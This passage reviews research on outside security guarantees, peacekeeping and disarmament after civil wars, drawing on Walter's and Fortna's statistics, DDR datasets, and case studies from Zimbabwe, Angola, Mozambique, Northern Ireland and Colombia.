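Walter tested her theory in 1997 on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Each had killed at least a thousand people a year in battle and involved rebels who could fight back against the national government. She counted a settlement as successful if the two sides had bargained over it, the opposition survived as a negotiating party, and the war did not resume for at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any explicit or implied promise by an outside power to protect the parties while they carried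 out the agreement. She called it weak if a foreign leader only promised publicly to intervene, moderate if at least 500 soldiers arrived beforehand, and strong if at least 10,000 did.

| | Ended in decisive victory | Ended in successful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 33 | 2 |
| Guarantee | 0 | 6 |

The correlation between outside guarantees and settlements is 0.841, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. But in 24 of the 33 wars that ended in victory, the parties never negotiated seriously, so there was no agreement to guarantee. It is fairer to compare only the 17 wars with serious negotiations. All six with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the other eleven, a correlation of 0.783.

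The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, were the wars without organized armies to disband. Colombia's two parties also agreed to divide political posts equally and take turns holding the presidency, so each knew in advance how much power it would have. Yemen's factions agreed on detailed political and military terms but never wrote them down.

Walter's finding that weaker guarantees went with more generous power-sharing rests on the six guaranteed settlements:

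| Settlement | Protection inside the new state | Outside guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | A southern government with its own revenue, and half of the army's southern command | Weak: the Ethiopian emperor's promise |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Extensive political and military power-sharing | Moderate |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | A fifth of lower-house seats and control of the air force for whites; rebel camps close to friendly borders | Moderate: 1,200 Commonwealth troops |
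| Nicaragua, 1989 | Self-governing zones for the Contra rebels on a fifth of the country's land; the defeated president kept command of the army | Moderate: 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers |
| Lebanon, 1958 | A four-member coalition cabinet | Strong: 14,000 American troops |
| Lebanon, 1976 | No political terms | Strong: 30,000 Syrian troops |

Only one of the six guarantees was weak, and both of the strong ones were in Lebanon, so the pattern may be due as much to Lebanon as to the guarantees.

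### How much six cases can bear

Walter's main result is unlikely to be due to luck. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six negotiations with guarantees would be among the eight that succeeded is about 1 in 440. But six successes out of six are weak evidence that guarantees always work, because guarantees that worked only three times in four would produce the same result 18 per cent of the time.

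The result also depends on a few judgements about individual wars. Historians usually treat the fighting in Lebanon from 1975 to 1990 as one civil war, which would make the 1976 settlement a failure. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, points out that Sudan's peace collapsed in 1983, after eleven years, so a five-year test counts it as a success. If both settlements counted as failures, four of the six guaranteed settlements and two of the other eleven would have succeeded. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1 time in 14.

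Under an agreement signed in August 1979, Guinea, Benin and Congo were to send a neutral force to Chad. It did not arrive on schedule, and the new government broke down by the following March. Walter counts this as a war without a guarantee, which is reasonable, since nobody was there to protect anyone. But a group deciding whether to disarm has to judge a promise before it knows whether the troops will come, so to that group Chad looks more like a guarantee that failed.

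### Whether guarantors pick the easy cases

A foreign government has good reason to offer a guarantee only when it thinks the parties want peace. Guarantees might then go mainly to settlements that would have held anyway. Because of this selection effect, the correlation between guarantees and lasting peace would exaggerate how much guarantees help.

As one check, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the two sides negotiated. Across all 41 wars, longer and deadlier ones were more likely to end in a settlement, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.37. Among the 17, both correlations fell to about 0.02. Long, deadly wars seem to make enemies more likely to negotiate, but not more likely to make peace once they do. Besides outside guarantees, the only factor that predicted successful negotiations was a military stalemate, with a correlation of 0.49. Mediators, ethnic divisions and the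 ease of dividing the country had no significant effect.

This check deals with wars in which nobody was ready to talk, but it cannot rule out that guarantors chose the most promising talks. In Uganda in 1985, for example, the government and the rebels agreed on a new national army and divided the seats on the ruling council. They asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force, but Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the agreement. Walter concludes that it failed for lack of a guarantee, but Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected it to fail.

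She also checked the history of the negotiations. If guarantees were superfluous, the parties should have signed as soon as they had settled their political differences. In many cases, they settled the political and economic questions first and then got stuck on security. This is good evidence that they feared the period after signing, but weaker evidence about how many settlements a guarantee saved.

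Walter also tried a regression to estimate the effect of guarantees while holding other factors constant. The method worked poorly because no guaranteed settlement in the data had failed, and she left the details out of the article.

### What the 2002 book changed

In *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended the data to 1992 and split the end of a war into three decisions: whether to negotiate, whether to strike a bargain and whether to carry it out. The parties signed a bargain in 62 per cent of negotiations but never implemented almost half of those bargains, so only about a third of negotiations brought peace. Implementation was the hardest step, as the theory of the vulnerability window would predict.

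Splitting the process into stages also revealed effects that the 1997 article had missed. The costs of a war and the rebels' aims influenced whether talks began. Mediation, a stalemate and territorial aims helped the parties reach a bargain. But outside security guarantees and power-sharing mattered most in getting them to sign and implement a settlement.

This gives power-sharing a bigger role than Walter gave it in 1997, when she wrote that the parties cared about it but that negotiations did not depend on it. She also found some evidence that the parties offer each other more when a third party is ready to protect them, which makes the effects of power-sharing and outside guarantees hard to separate.

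She also came to require less of the third party. In the 1997 article she warned that observers without military backup would achieve little, but in the book she accepts verification as an alternative to enforcement. A third party that only verifies still can't stop an attack.

### How long peace lasts

Walter had studied whether wars end in settlements, while Fortna studied whether peace lasts once the fighting stops, however it stopped. She used 115 periods of peace after civil wars and followed them to the end of 1999. In 47 of them, the same parties went back to war.

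At first glance, peacekeepers seemed to make almost no difference to whether war resumed. It resumed in 39 per cent of cases with peacekeepers and 42 per cent of cases without them. After the Cold War, the figures were 36 per cent with UN missions and 37 per cent without them.

But the UN rarely sends peacekeepers where one side has won outright, and over the whole period since 1945 peace lasted longest after outright victories. If we leave those wars out of the post-Cold War figures, war resumed in 8 of 23 cases (35 per cent) with UN peacekeepers and 8 of 16 (50 per cent) without them.

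Fortna looked for other signs that peacekeepers choose easy cases, and concluded that missions needing the parties' consent tend to go to harder ones, so a raw comparison makes them look less useful than they are. Peacekeepers went to 78 per cent of the wars that ended in an informal truce but about 60 per cent of those that ended in a treaty. After the Cold War, consent-based missions were less likely to follow a treaty than a truce, even allowing for other differences. They were also less likely to go to countries with large armies.

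To correct for this, she estimated the risk of war resuming at each point in time while holding constant how the war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed and several features of the country. Her results are hazard ratios, where 1 means that peacekeepers make no difference to the risk and 0.5 means that they halve it.

She distinguished four kinds of mission. Observer missions are small and unarmed. Traditional peacekeepers are lightly armed and can usually shoot only in self-defence. Multidimensional missions add civilians who monitor elections, police and human rights. Enforcement missions are larger and better armed, and do not need the parties' consent. The table gives her estimates for the years after the Cold War. The last column also counts peace that lasted after a mission left as part of that mission's effect.

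| | Hazard ratio while the mission was present | Hazard ratio including the years after it left |
|---|---|---|
| Any peacekeeping | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Observers | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Traditional | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Multidimensional | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Enforcement | 0.57 | 0.27 |

If a country without peacekeepers has a 10 per cent chance of returning to war each year, its risk over five years is 41 per cent. With peacekeepers, a hazard ratio of 0.32 would reduce that to 15 per cent. But this estimate rests on only 51 cases, and Fortna's reported margin of error implies a true ratio between about 0.11 and 0.96, so the five-year risk could be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 40. The figures for single types of mission are even less certain. For example, the UN and others sent only seven observer missions in this period, and war resumed after one of them.

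In the last column, which also counts the years after peacekeepers left, the overall effect of missions looks larger. If former enemies had usually gone back to war when the peacekeepers left, including those years would have made missions look less effective. This bears on the worry that a guarantee is worthless once the guarantor leaves, although Fortna's tests suggest that the effect fades with time.

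For the whole period since 1947, the hazard ratio for renewed war while peacekeepers were present was 0.68, and chance could explain the difference from 1. Fortna attributes the change after 1989 to differences in the missions, because before then outsiders mostly intervened to contain a conflict or help end colonial rule.

Her method can correct only for what she could measure. Three of the four kinds of mission need the parties' consent, and a leader who plans to return to war has a reason to refuse it. Nobody can observe such plans, so some of the apparent benefit of peacekeeping may come from the intentions of the leaders who consented. The data also probably miss some failures among the cases without peacekeepers, because historians are more likely to overlook a ceasefire that collapsed within days if no peacekeepers were there. Those omissions would make peacekeeping look less effective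 than it is.

Failures of the kind missing from Walter's first data also occurred in the 1990s. War resumed in nine of the 25 cases with UN peacekeepers, including Rwanda after 1993 and Angola after both 1991 and 1994. Some of these missions had not promised to protect anyone, so the failures do not refute her theory, but they show that the presence of foreign personnel is not enough to prevent a return to war.

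Fortna recounts that three earlier studies disagreed. Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild looked only at negotiated settlements and found in 2001 that third-party involvement made peace last substantially longer. Doyle and Sambanis found strong benefits from multidimensional missions but none from traditional ones. Dubey applied more sophisticated methods to Doyle and Sambanis's data and found no significant effect.

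Later work has mostly favoured peacekeeping. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the statistical research and concluded that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why. Two of the three had done much of the founding research, but they acknowledge that interventions can do harm and that the statistical research has limits.

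### Force, observers and political reform

Researchers disagree more about what makes outsiders effective. Walter advised in 1997 that peacekeepers help to end a war only if they are backed by a promise to use force. *External intervention in civil wars*, a King's College London thesis, supports her and finds that troops on the ground with a mandate to intervene are more effective than a promised guarantee.

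In Fortna's figures, by contrast, unarmed observers and lightly armed peacekeepers had lower hazard ratios than enforcement missions. Walter could not have found this in her 1997 data because she had no separate category for unarmed observers.

But Fortna's ranking does not prove that weapons are useless, because every enforcement mission in her data went to a war with at least three factions, and many worked without the parties' full consent. Observers usually go where the parties have agreed to let them in, so they may succeed because both sides already want peace and mainly need to know that the other is complying. The same observers would be much less use to a rebel group facing a government that would attack if it could.

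Central America is the natural place to look for evidence that political reform can replace force. The UN sent peacekeepers after the wars in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala, and none of these wars had resumed by the end of 1999. The mission in El Salvador was multidimensional, which meant that much of its work was civilian. In Nicaragua the Contras got elections and land they could police themselves.

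These cases show that peace can last without a large foreign army, but not that reform was enough on its own, because all three countries had UN peacekeepers and Nicaragua also had the Venezuelan paratroopers. Reform also did not always reach the institutions that a disarmed group would depend on. *Security Sector Reform as a Wicked Problem* notes that El Salvador did not reform its courts, and links this to the return of wartime police officers to service.

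### Whether rebels should keep their own units

Walter noticed that the demand to disarm often made former enemies more afraid of an attack. Few believed the other side would give up all its weapons, since anyone could hide some or buy new ones. She found that letting each side keep weapons the other could see made both more likely to carry out the agreement.

Keeping separate forces risks making it easier to return to war. In Sudan, the southerners' share of the army may have delayed the return to war, made it easier, or both.

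South Africa merged the old apartheid army and the liberation fighters into a new army. Kaplan (2024), in *Reintegration Around the World*, reports that officers of the old army dominated the process and that only 19,000 of about 42,000 liberation fighters had joined by July 1998. Under Walter's theory, a rebel group should fear roughly this outcome, yet civil war did not return. The liberation movement had won the 1994 election, however, so its fighters were joining an army under a government led by their own side. The danger of merging armies probably depends on who controls the government.

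### What the data on disarmament add

Most of this research treats disarmament as background. Walter recorded who promised to protect the parties, and Fortna recorded who sent peacekeepers, but neither measured how many weapons each side gave up or when. Several new datasets are meant to fill this gap.

Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, found that parties promised some element of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) in only 47 per cent of the agreements they coded, and all three in 26.9 per cent. Parties seem to save DDR for the main agreement. Muggah and Rieger (2012), in *Negotiating Disarmament and Demobilisation in Peace Processes*, found DDR provisions in more than half of 37 comprehensive agreements but in fewer than 5 per cent of 640 related accords, protocols and resolutions.

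Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, examined the 78 agreements, out of 292, that covered the full sequence of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR). Third parties had a role in 62 per cent of these provisions, and 55 per cent set up a national commission to run the process. The DDR terms of about 30 agreements therefore gave outsiders no part, though some of those agreements may have provided for foreign monitors elsewhere in the text. Where the terms do mention a third party, it may just pay for training or give advice, neither of which protects anyone.

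Promises on paper are also a poor guide to what happens. Kaplan collected records of 149 DDR programmes in 54 countries between 1953 and 2020, almost three times as many as earlier researchers had counted. He used a broad definition that includes cuts to government armies, and only 17 programmes offered everything from disarmament to long-term reintegration. His findings on delivery are discouraging:

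- In 33 programmes, fighters received the promised services late or not at all.
- In 23 programmes, armed groups re-recruited significant numbers of former fighters.
- Only 49 programmes had a formal evaluation that he could find.

The 23 cases of re-recruitment are about 15 per cent of the total, but the true share is probably higher because nobody looked closely at most of the programmes. These figures do not show that DDR fails, because Kaplan did not compare them with wars that ended without a programme, and 67 of his programmes took place during fighting, when recruiters would have been busy anyway. The single-country studies he cites also conflict. In Tajikistan, DDR may have kept fighters from remobilizing, while in Afghanistan it may have helped the Taliban to recruit.

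The evidence is thinnest on monitoring. PRIO's *DISARM*, a research project in Oslo from 2021 to 2025, starts from the observation that disarmament rarely collects every weapon, and its researchers have examined whether handing in arms also matters as a symbol. If disarmament is usually incomplete and partly symbolic, the number of guns collected is a poor measure of whether a group can still fight. A direct test would compare how often war resumes after disarmament with and without verification. A paper on the 2023 conference programme of the British International Studies Association, BISA (2023), proposed such a test, using a return to war within five years as the measure, and noted how little research there was despite the billions spent on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR).

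There is a little more evidence on the order of steps. *Security Sector Reform as a Wicked Problem* describes the usual sequence as disarmament, demobilization and reintegration first, reform of the army and police second, and reform of the courts last, if at all. It criticizes this sequence because donors often lose interest before the later reforms are finished. This order also lengthens the period in which a disarming group is vulnerable.

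Gong and Cho's *Timing Matters* found that DDR programmes within UN missions between 1989 and 2019 made fighting between non-state groups more likely, though less so if the programmes began early in the mission. One possible reason is that a group that disarms to make peace with the government becomes an easy target for its other rivals, as former FARC members have found in Colombia. But the UN may also run more of these programmes in countries that already have many armed groups, and may start them early where conditions are calmer, so the result is a weak argument for rushing disarmament.

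A newer dataset, DDR-40, could help to separate these explanations. Sharif introduced it in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (2026). The dataset covers 83 programmes between 1980 and 2020, with an average of about five years of records for each. For every year, it scores how far disarmament, demobilization and reintegration had progressed and tracks amnesties, prisoner releases and reforms of the army, courts and elections. Researchers can use these data to check whether groups are more likely to return to war in years when they have handed in most of their weapons but the government has not yet delivered promised reforms. They would still have to account for governments that delay reform because they expect the rebels to return to war.

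## Case studies of armed groups that agreed to disarm

Statistics on civil-war settlements record whether an outsider gave a guarantee and whether the war resumed. To see what happened in between, researchers have to follow individual cases through the vulnerability window. In each case, they can ask who became exposed and when, who held the weapons, who had promised what, and what happened at the most dangerous step.

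### Zimbabwe: an election among three armies

In December 1979 the government of Rhodesia and two guerrilla movements agreed in London to a ceasefire, a short return to British rule and an election. By then Rhodesia had a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, but a white general still commanded its forces. Robert Mugabe led the larger movement, ZANU, and Joshua Nkomo led its rival, ZAPU. Both men had long distrusted such plans. In a 1977 statement that Walter quotes, they complained of being asked to be "protected by nothing else but faith".

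The agreement dealt with this fear by letting both sides keep their weapons. The guerrillas gathered in large camps called assembly points, most of them near the borders with Zambia and Mozambique, where both movements had bases. The Rhodesian forces returned to their barracks. A Commonwealth force lived alongside both. Walter puts it at 1,200 troops, while Anzac Portal's *Australian peacekeepers in Southern Rhodesia with CMF 1979 to 1980* gives about 1,500, of whom 1,200 were British. The Australian War Memorial puts the number of guerrillas at some 22,000, about fifteen for every monitor even on the higher figure.

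The ceasefire monitors in Rhodesia could not have stopped an attack. According to Hansard, the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that their role was to monitor the ceasefire under the British governor. Officers who arrived early found that almost everyone in the country expected an attack on the isolated monitoring teams on their first night. The monitors protected the guerrillas only because anyone who attacked the camps would probably have killed British soldiers too.

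Gathering in camps was dangerous for armies that had survived by staying dispersed. Tendi's *Soldiers contra Diplomats* describes how this step nearly ended the Rhodesian ceasefire. The guerrillas had from 29 December to 4 January to report to the camps. In London, the Rhodesians had given the impression that most guerrillas were near the country's borders, but the guerrillas were spread throughout the country, and many had to travel far in the rainy season. When the week ended, the Rhodesian commander, Peter Walls, said his forces now had the right to "clobber" anyone still outside. Nkomo's commander, Dumiso Dabengwa, protested that British diplomats had led him to believe he could have more time.

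The head of the monitoring force, General John Acland, had never heard of any such promise. He persuaded the governor, Christopher Soames, to extend the deadline, which infuriated Walls. The monitoring force did not have to fire a shot, but someone with authority over the ceasefire had to decide quickly that missing the deadline was not a sign of bad faith.

Each side also hedged against the agreement failing. Walls kept South African troops in the south of the country, although the agreement allowed no foreign soldiers except the monitors. Acland learned of the troops only after the press reported their presence in January, and Walls told him that the British foreign secretary had privately accepted it. Many of Mugabe's fighters never entered the camps. Rhodesian special forces prepared an operation to kill Mugabe and called it off hours before it was due to start.

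Tendi blames the secret promises on diplomats who wanted a settlement almost regardless of the consequences. The diplomats also planned to start the ceasefire within seven days of the monitors leaving home, so that nobody would have time to back out. The soldiers thought this was reckless because the country was the size of France and had poor roads. The talks overran, which gave the soldiers extra time. Both sides had a point, because ambiguous promises helped to get the signatures but made the agreement harder to carry out.

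Mugabe's party won 57 of the 100 seats in February 1980 and Nkomo's won 20. Some diplomats had wanted to ban several of Mugabe's candidates for intimidating voters, but the soldiers argued that this would restart the war. The result gave control of the state to the movement with the most guerrillas, which therefore had no reason to resume fighting. The three armies merged only afterwards. The monitors had left by then, though British trainers advised the new army.

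The merger left Nkomo's side vulnerable. In 1982 the government announced that it had found arms caches on properties linked to his party, dismissed him from the cabinet and arrested Dabengwa. From 1983 an army brigade loyal to Mugabe killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000, in the regions that supported Nkomo. Zimbabwe's settlement counts as successful under Walter's five-year test, but Nkomo's followers faced the worst danger after the foreign troops had left, from a former ally.

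### Angola: voting before the armies had gone

The Angolan government and the UNITA rebels, led by Jonas Savimbi, signed a peace agreement in May 1991 after sixteen years of war. They promised to gather their troops, send most of them home, merge the rest into an army of 50,000 and hold an election by the end of November 1992. Joint teams would monitor these steps. The UN sent about 350 unarmed military observers to check that the teams did their work, in a country twice the size of France, but no outsider promised to protect either side.

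Angola's election went ahead on 29 and 30 September 1992, although demobilization was far from complete. At the start of September, more than half the soldiers due to leave were still in uniform, and UNITA had released a smaller share of its troops than the government had. The joint army had fewer than 10,000 soldiers when the two old armies formally dissolved, two days before the vote. The government had also moved some of its soldiers into a new riot police, which UNITA saw as a way of keeping an army under another name.

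President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under 50 per cent of the vote and Savimbi 40 per cent, so the law required a second round. Savimbi alleged fraud and withdrew his generals from the joint army. At the end of October fighting broke out in the capital, Luanda, where government forces and armed civilians killed many UNITA members, including the party's vice-president. UNITA then captured much of the country. UNITA's politicians had been exposed in a city that the government controlled, and government officials had been exposed in provinces that the government's army could no longer hold.

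Walter argues that foreign commentators who called Savimbi a sore loser paid little attention to how completely an election could shut out the losing side. The winner would appoint the government and control the new army, and UNITA had no outside protector if the winner abused that power. Her point explains why losing frightened UNITA, but it doesn't show that Savimbi would have accepted defeat on safer terms.

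### Mozambique: what the UN changed

Mozambique's government, run by the Frelimo party, and the Renamo rebels signed their peace agreement in October 1992. In December 1990 the government had adopted a constitution that allowed the multiparty system Renamo had fought for, but the talks lasted almost two more years. Walter found that most of the negotiations concerned what both sides called guarantees: whether the ceasefire would be safe, and how Renamo could hold the government to its word after disarming. Renamo wanted a large UN operation and wanted to keep running the areas it held during the transition. The two sides began to carry out the agreement only after they had set up this "dual administration" and UN troops had arrived.

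The UN took a different approach from the one it had taken in Angola:

| | Angola, 1991–92 | Mozambique, 1992–94 |
|---|---|---|
| UN military presence | About 350 unarmed observers | About 6,500 troops and observers at its peak |
| Main responsibility for supervision | The two former enemies | A commission chaired by the UN |
| Demobilization when voting began | Less than half complete a few weeks earlier | Complete about two months earlier |
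| Date of the election | Kept to the original timetable | Put back a year, to October 1994 |

The UN troops arrived months late, and Renamo refused to send its fighters into camps until most of them were in place. Fighters began gathering at the end of 1993 and leaving for civilian life the following March. By late August 1994, nearly 80,000 soldiers from the two sides had gone home. Only about 12,000 joined the new army, out of a planned 30,000. Many soldiers were so keen to leave that they rioted in the camps over delays.

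Some people still took precautions in case the peace failed. Walter describes a rebel officer who buried a small cache of grenades. The officer probably meant to protect himself, but an opponent who found the grenades could not have known that.

The most dangerous moment came on the eve of the election, when Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott. Foreign governments and the UN promised to investigate his complaints, and he returned to the race within about a day. He then lost and accepted the result. By then he had little left to fight with, and donors had paid millions of dollars to help Renamo become a political party.

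Other observers attribute the peace to the military stalemate, a severe drought, the loss of foreign sponsors and patient mediation. Walter replies that all of these were present years earlier without bringing peace. But she acknowledges that they may have had more effect together than separately, and her account of the talks cannot rule that out.

A second attempt in Angola, under an agreement signed in 1994, is a better test of what UN troops can do. The UN sent about 7,000 soldiers, more than it had sent to Mozambique. UNITA handed in many old weapons but kept its best units back, and full-scale war returned in 1998. The war ended in 2002, soon after the army killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi. UNITA had once asked for 12,000 troops, so it could argue that the guarantee was too small. But it also had diamond mines to pay for a war, which Renamo in Mozambique did not. A guarantor can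 reassure a group that is afraid to disarm, but has much less influence over one that believes it can still win.

### Northern Ireland: verification without details

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The nationalist side included Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to give up all their weapons within two years. The agreement did not say whether the IRA had to start disarming before Sinn Féin entered government.

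The risks here differed from those in the African cases. The British army had always been far stronger than the IRA, so the IRA's rifles were not what kept the army from destroying republican districts. But some people in those districts feared loyalist gangs, who kept most of their weapons until 2009 or later. Republican leaders also feared a split. Dissidents had already broken away, and their bomb in Omagh killed 29 people in August 1998. Unionists feared governing alongside a party that could return to violence whenever it did not get its way.

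The largest unionist party, led by David Trimble, at first refused to enter government until the IRA gave up some weapons. The IRA regarded that as a demand to surrender. The two issues then moved forward in turns:

| Date | Weapons | Power-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | The IRA appoints someone to talk to the disarmament commission | Trimble enters government with Sinn Féin |
| February 2000 | The IRA has given up nothing | London suspends the government after ten weeks |
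| May–June 2000 | The IRA promises to put its arms beyond use and lets two outsiders inspect some dumps | London restores the government |
| October 2001 | The IRA puts a first batch beyond use | Trimble, who had resigned in July, returns in November |
| October 2002 | The IRA has put a second batch beyond use, in April | London suspends the government after police allege IRA spying |
| October 2003 | The IRA puts a third batch beyond use | Trimble halts a deal to restore the government |
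| September 2005 | The commission reports that the IRA has given up all its arms | The government returns only in May 2007 |

The British and Irish governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning in 1997 under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. Its members watched the IRA put weapons beyond use and made an inventory, but they did not publish the amounts, methods or places. The law also barred prosecutors from using the weapons as evidence. Without that rule, an IRA member who handed over a rifle might have given the police proof of a murder.

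The inspections of 2000 got around the first deadlock. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, later president of South Africa, visited several IRA arms dumps. They reported that the weapons were secure and that nobody could use them without the inspectors finding out. The IRA had not yet given up any weapons, so this was closer to Nepal's locked stores than to disarmament, but it was enough for Trimble to return to government.

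Secrecy did the most damage in October 2003. De Chastelain said that the third batch of IRA weapons was larger than the second, but he had promised the IRA not to give details. Trimble said this was not enough to convince his supporters and stopped the deal. The following month his party lost its lead among unionists to Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement from the start. Other grievances contributed to that defeat, but the commission had given Trimble few details he could use to justify the risks he had taken.

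In 2004 the unionist leader Ian Paisley demanded photographs of the IRA's disarmament. He also said that the IRA should wear sackcloth and ashes, which confirmed republicans' suspicion that he wanted to humiliate them. The IRA refused to let any photographs be published. Its leaders needed their members' consent, and a photograph of broken rifles would have looked like defeat to those members. Avoiding that impression had replaced hiding anything an enemy could use in an attack as the IRA's main reason for secrecy.

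When the IRA put its remaining weapons beyond use in 2005, a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a former head of the Methodist Church in Ireland, Harold Good, watched alongside the international disarmament commission. Both said they were certain the arms were gone. The commission said its inventory matched British and Irish intelligence estimates. The unionist leader Ian Paisley objected that the IRA had approved the witnesses and that there were still no photographs. A few months later, a separate body that monitored paramilitary groups said it had heard that some weapons remained, though it thought local members might have kept them without their leaders' approval.

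Witnesses can confirm that a group destroyed the weapons they were shown, but not that it kept no others. Paisley entered government with Sinn Féin twenty months after the IRA's witnessed disarmament, following further reports that the IRA had ended its campaign and Sinn Féin's agreement to support the police. By then unionists could judge the IRA by its conduct, which probably reassured them more than another inventory of weapons would have. The delay was tolerable because the British state still governed and policed Northern Ireland while the parties argued, a protection that countries emerging from civil war seldom have.

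### Colombia: the danger after the last weapon

The FARC's disarmament was quicker and more open than Northern Ireland's. Under a revised timetable, its fighters were to give UN observers 30 per cent of their weapons by 7 June 2017, another 30 per cent by 14 June and the rest by 20 June. They finished about a week late. The UN published running totals, which Northern Ireland's commission never did, and kept the weapons from the army until they were unusable.

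The handover caused no massacre and no return to war by the FARC as a whole. But by late September 2026 the UN mission had counted 501 killings among the roughly 14,100 people who signed up to the peace process, or about one in 28. That is about 360 killings a year for every 100,000 people, compared with a national rate of around 25. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having been in the FARC, because many former fighters are men living in the most violent parts of the country, but the gap is very large. The mission had also verified 185 attempted killings and 56 enforced disappearances, according to Infobae's *La ONU critica la falta de detalles del gobierno colombiano* (2026).

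Other counts of the killings differ slightly. Blu Radio's *Más de 500 firmantes de paz han sido asesinados en Colombia* (2026) reports that a legal defence service for former fighters had recorded 512 killings by the end of August 2026. More than half, 278, happened between 2018 and 2022, an average of almost six a month. The deadliest years therefore began more than a year after the fighters handed in their last rifles.

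Killings of former guerrillas who signed Colombia's peace agreement rose by 38.5 per cent in 2025, according to Diario Libre's *Más de 500 exguerrilleros firmantes del acuerdo de paz en Colombia* (2026). They were less frequent in 2026, with 13 verified by the UN by late September, but attempted killings rose from five in 2025 to 15. EFE's *Guterres advierte de riesgos para el acuerdo de paz* notes that six of the eight killings in the latest quarter took place in August. President Abelardo de la Espriella took office that month, ended talks with armed groups and stepped up military operations. Six deaths are too few to show that the change of policy caused them.

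The United Nations (2026) reports that armed groups threaten former fighters, extort money from their businesses and pressure them to join. One group of former fighters had to move after its leader was killed in 2020, and it did not receive permanent land until 2026.

The Colombian state has punished few of those responsible for attacks on former fighters. By June 2026 prosecutors had obtained 109 convictions, only five of them against the main instigators. Even if each conviction were for a separate attack, they would cover only about 15 per cent of the killings, attempted killings and disappearances that the UN had verified by September. Outside scrutiny has also weakened. The Security Council had already narrowed the UN mission's work in 2025, a year before the latest cut, according to Infobae's *ONU renovó hasta 2027 la Misión de Verificación en Colombia* (2026).

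Some FARC members never disarmed, and others later took up arms again. The Estado Mayor Central (EMC) grew out of units that rejected the agreement. In August 2019, Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, announced a return to war and accused the state of betrayal. American prosecutors had already charged one of his closest colleagues with drug trafficking, so he may have feared extradition as much as assassination. In May 2026, the EMC fought a rival faction in the department of Guaviare. Officials recovered the bodies of almost 50 people there, including 11 children.

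It is unclear how much Colombia's armed groups have grown. The country's UN ambassador put their membership at 20,420 in 2016 and 29,004 in 2026. The foreign minister told the Security Council that it had risen from 6,000 to almost 30,000. The Associated Press could not verify the foreign minister's figures. The two starting figures differ by about 14,000, roughly the number of people who left the FARC, so the higher one may include the FARC and the lower one exclude it. If so, new recruits have more than replaced the fighters who disarmed.

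Most former fighters have nevertheless stayed out of the war. More than 11,000 are still in the reintegration programme. About 3,000 are no longer in it, but they include people who died or simply left, so this figure is not a count of those who rearmed.

A smaller group may now face the uncertainty that the FARC faced in 2017. On 18 June 2026, 99 members of the Coordinadora Nacional – Ejército Bolivariano gathered in the department of Putumayo and disarmed as part of talks with the government. Seven weeks later that government left office, and its successor ended the talks.

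### Comparing the cases

| | Who was most exposed | Who held the weapons | What outsiders offered | The most dangerous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Guerrillas in the camps, then Nkomo's followers | Each army kept its own | A small British-led force beside the fighters | The governor gave late guerrillas more time |
| Angola, 1991–92 | UNITA politicians in Luanda and officials in the provinces | Mostly the two armies | Observation only | Savimbi rejected the election and war resumed |
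| Mozambique | Renamo, once its troops went home | UN-supervised camps, apart from hidden stocks | Thousands of UN troops | Renamo called a boycott and then took part |
| Northern Ireland | Unionists in government, and republican leaders who feared a split | The IRA, until it put them beyond use | Two governments and an independent commission | Power-sharing collapsed, but war did not resume |
| Colombia | Former fighters in rural areas | The UN, until they were unusable | Verification, with protection left to the state | The handover succeeded and the killings followed |

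Zimbabwe is an exception to the usual lesson from Angola and Mozambique that armies should demobilize before an election. Three undefeated armies were still intact when Zimbabweans voted, and the peace held at first. The obvious difference is that the strongest guerrilla movement won in Zimbabwe, while the loser in Angola was a rebel leader who could still fight a national war. Demobilizing first therefore mainly protects against an election loss by a side that can still fight, and nobody can know beforehand whether that will happen.

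In all five cases the disarming side kept or received something besides a written promise, such as a nearby border, a few hidden weapons, UN troops or a share in government. How well these safeguards worked depended on whether they matched the danger the group faced. Storing the FARC's weapons in UN containers kept them away from the army but did not protect the group from drug traffickers. Ginifer (2001) concludes in *The international and regional management of arms in peace processes* that giving up weapons often leaves parties vulnerable, particularly when they are also merging their armies and political institutions. This happened in Zimbabwe, where Mugabe used the merged army against his former partner.

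Statistical studies can show that guarantees and peace tend to go together, and case studies that follow events in order help show how one might lead to the other. Zimbabwe appears in Walter's statistics as one settlement with a moderate guarantee, but the records of those weeks show that the guarantee depended on Acland reaching the governor before Walls gave an order. The timing of Mozambique's talks is also evidence about Renamo's motives, because Renamo kept negotiating over its safety long after it had won its main political demand.

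Knowing the outcome can distort these case studies. If Savimbi had won in 1992, historians might now praise the UN for running an election cheaply. Participants also remember events in ways that favour them. Tendi concludes that British soldiers saved the Zimbabwean ceasefire from British diplomats, but he relies heavily on Acland's private papers and interviews with officers. He also interviewed diplomats, one of whom, Robin Renwick, remembered Acland mainly as a soldier who disliked the agreement he had to carry out.

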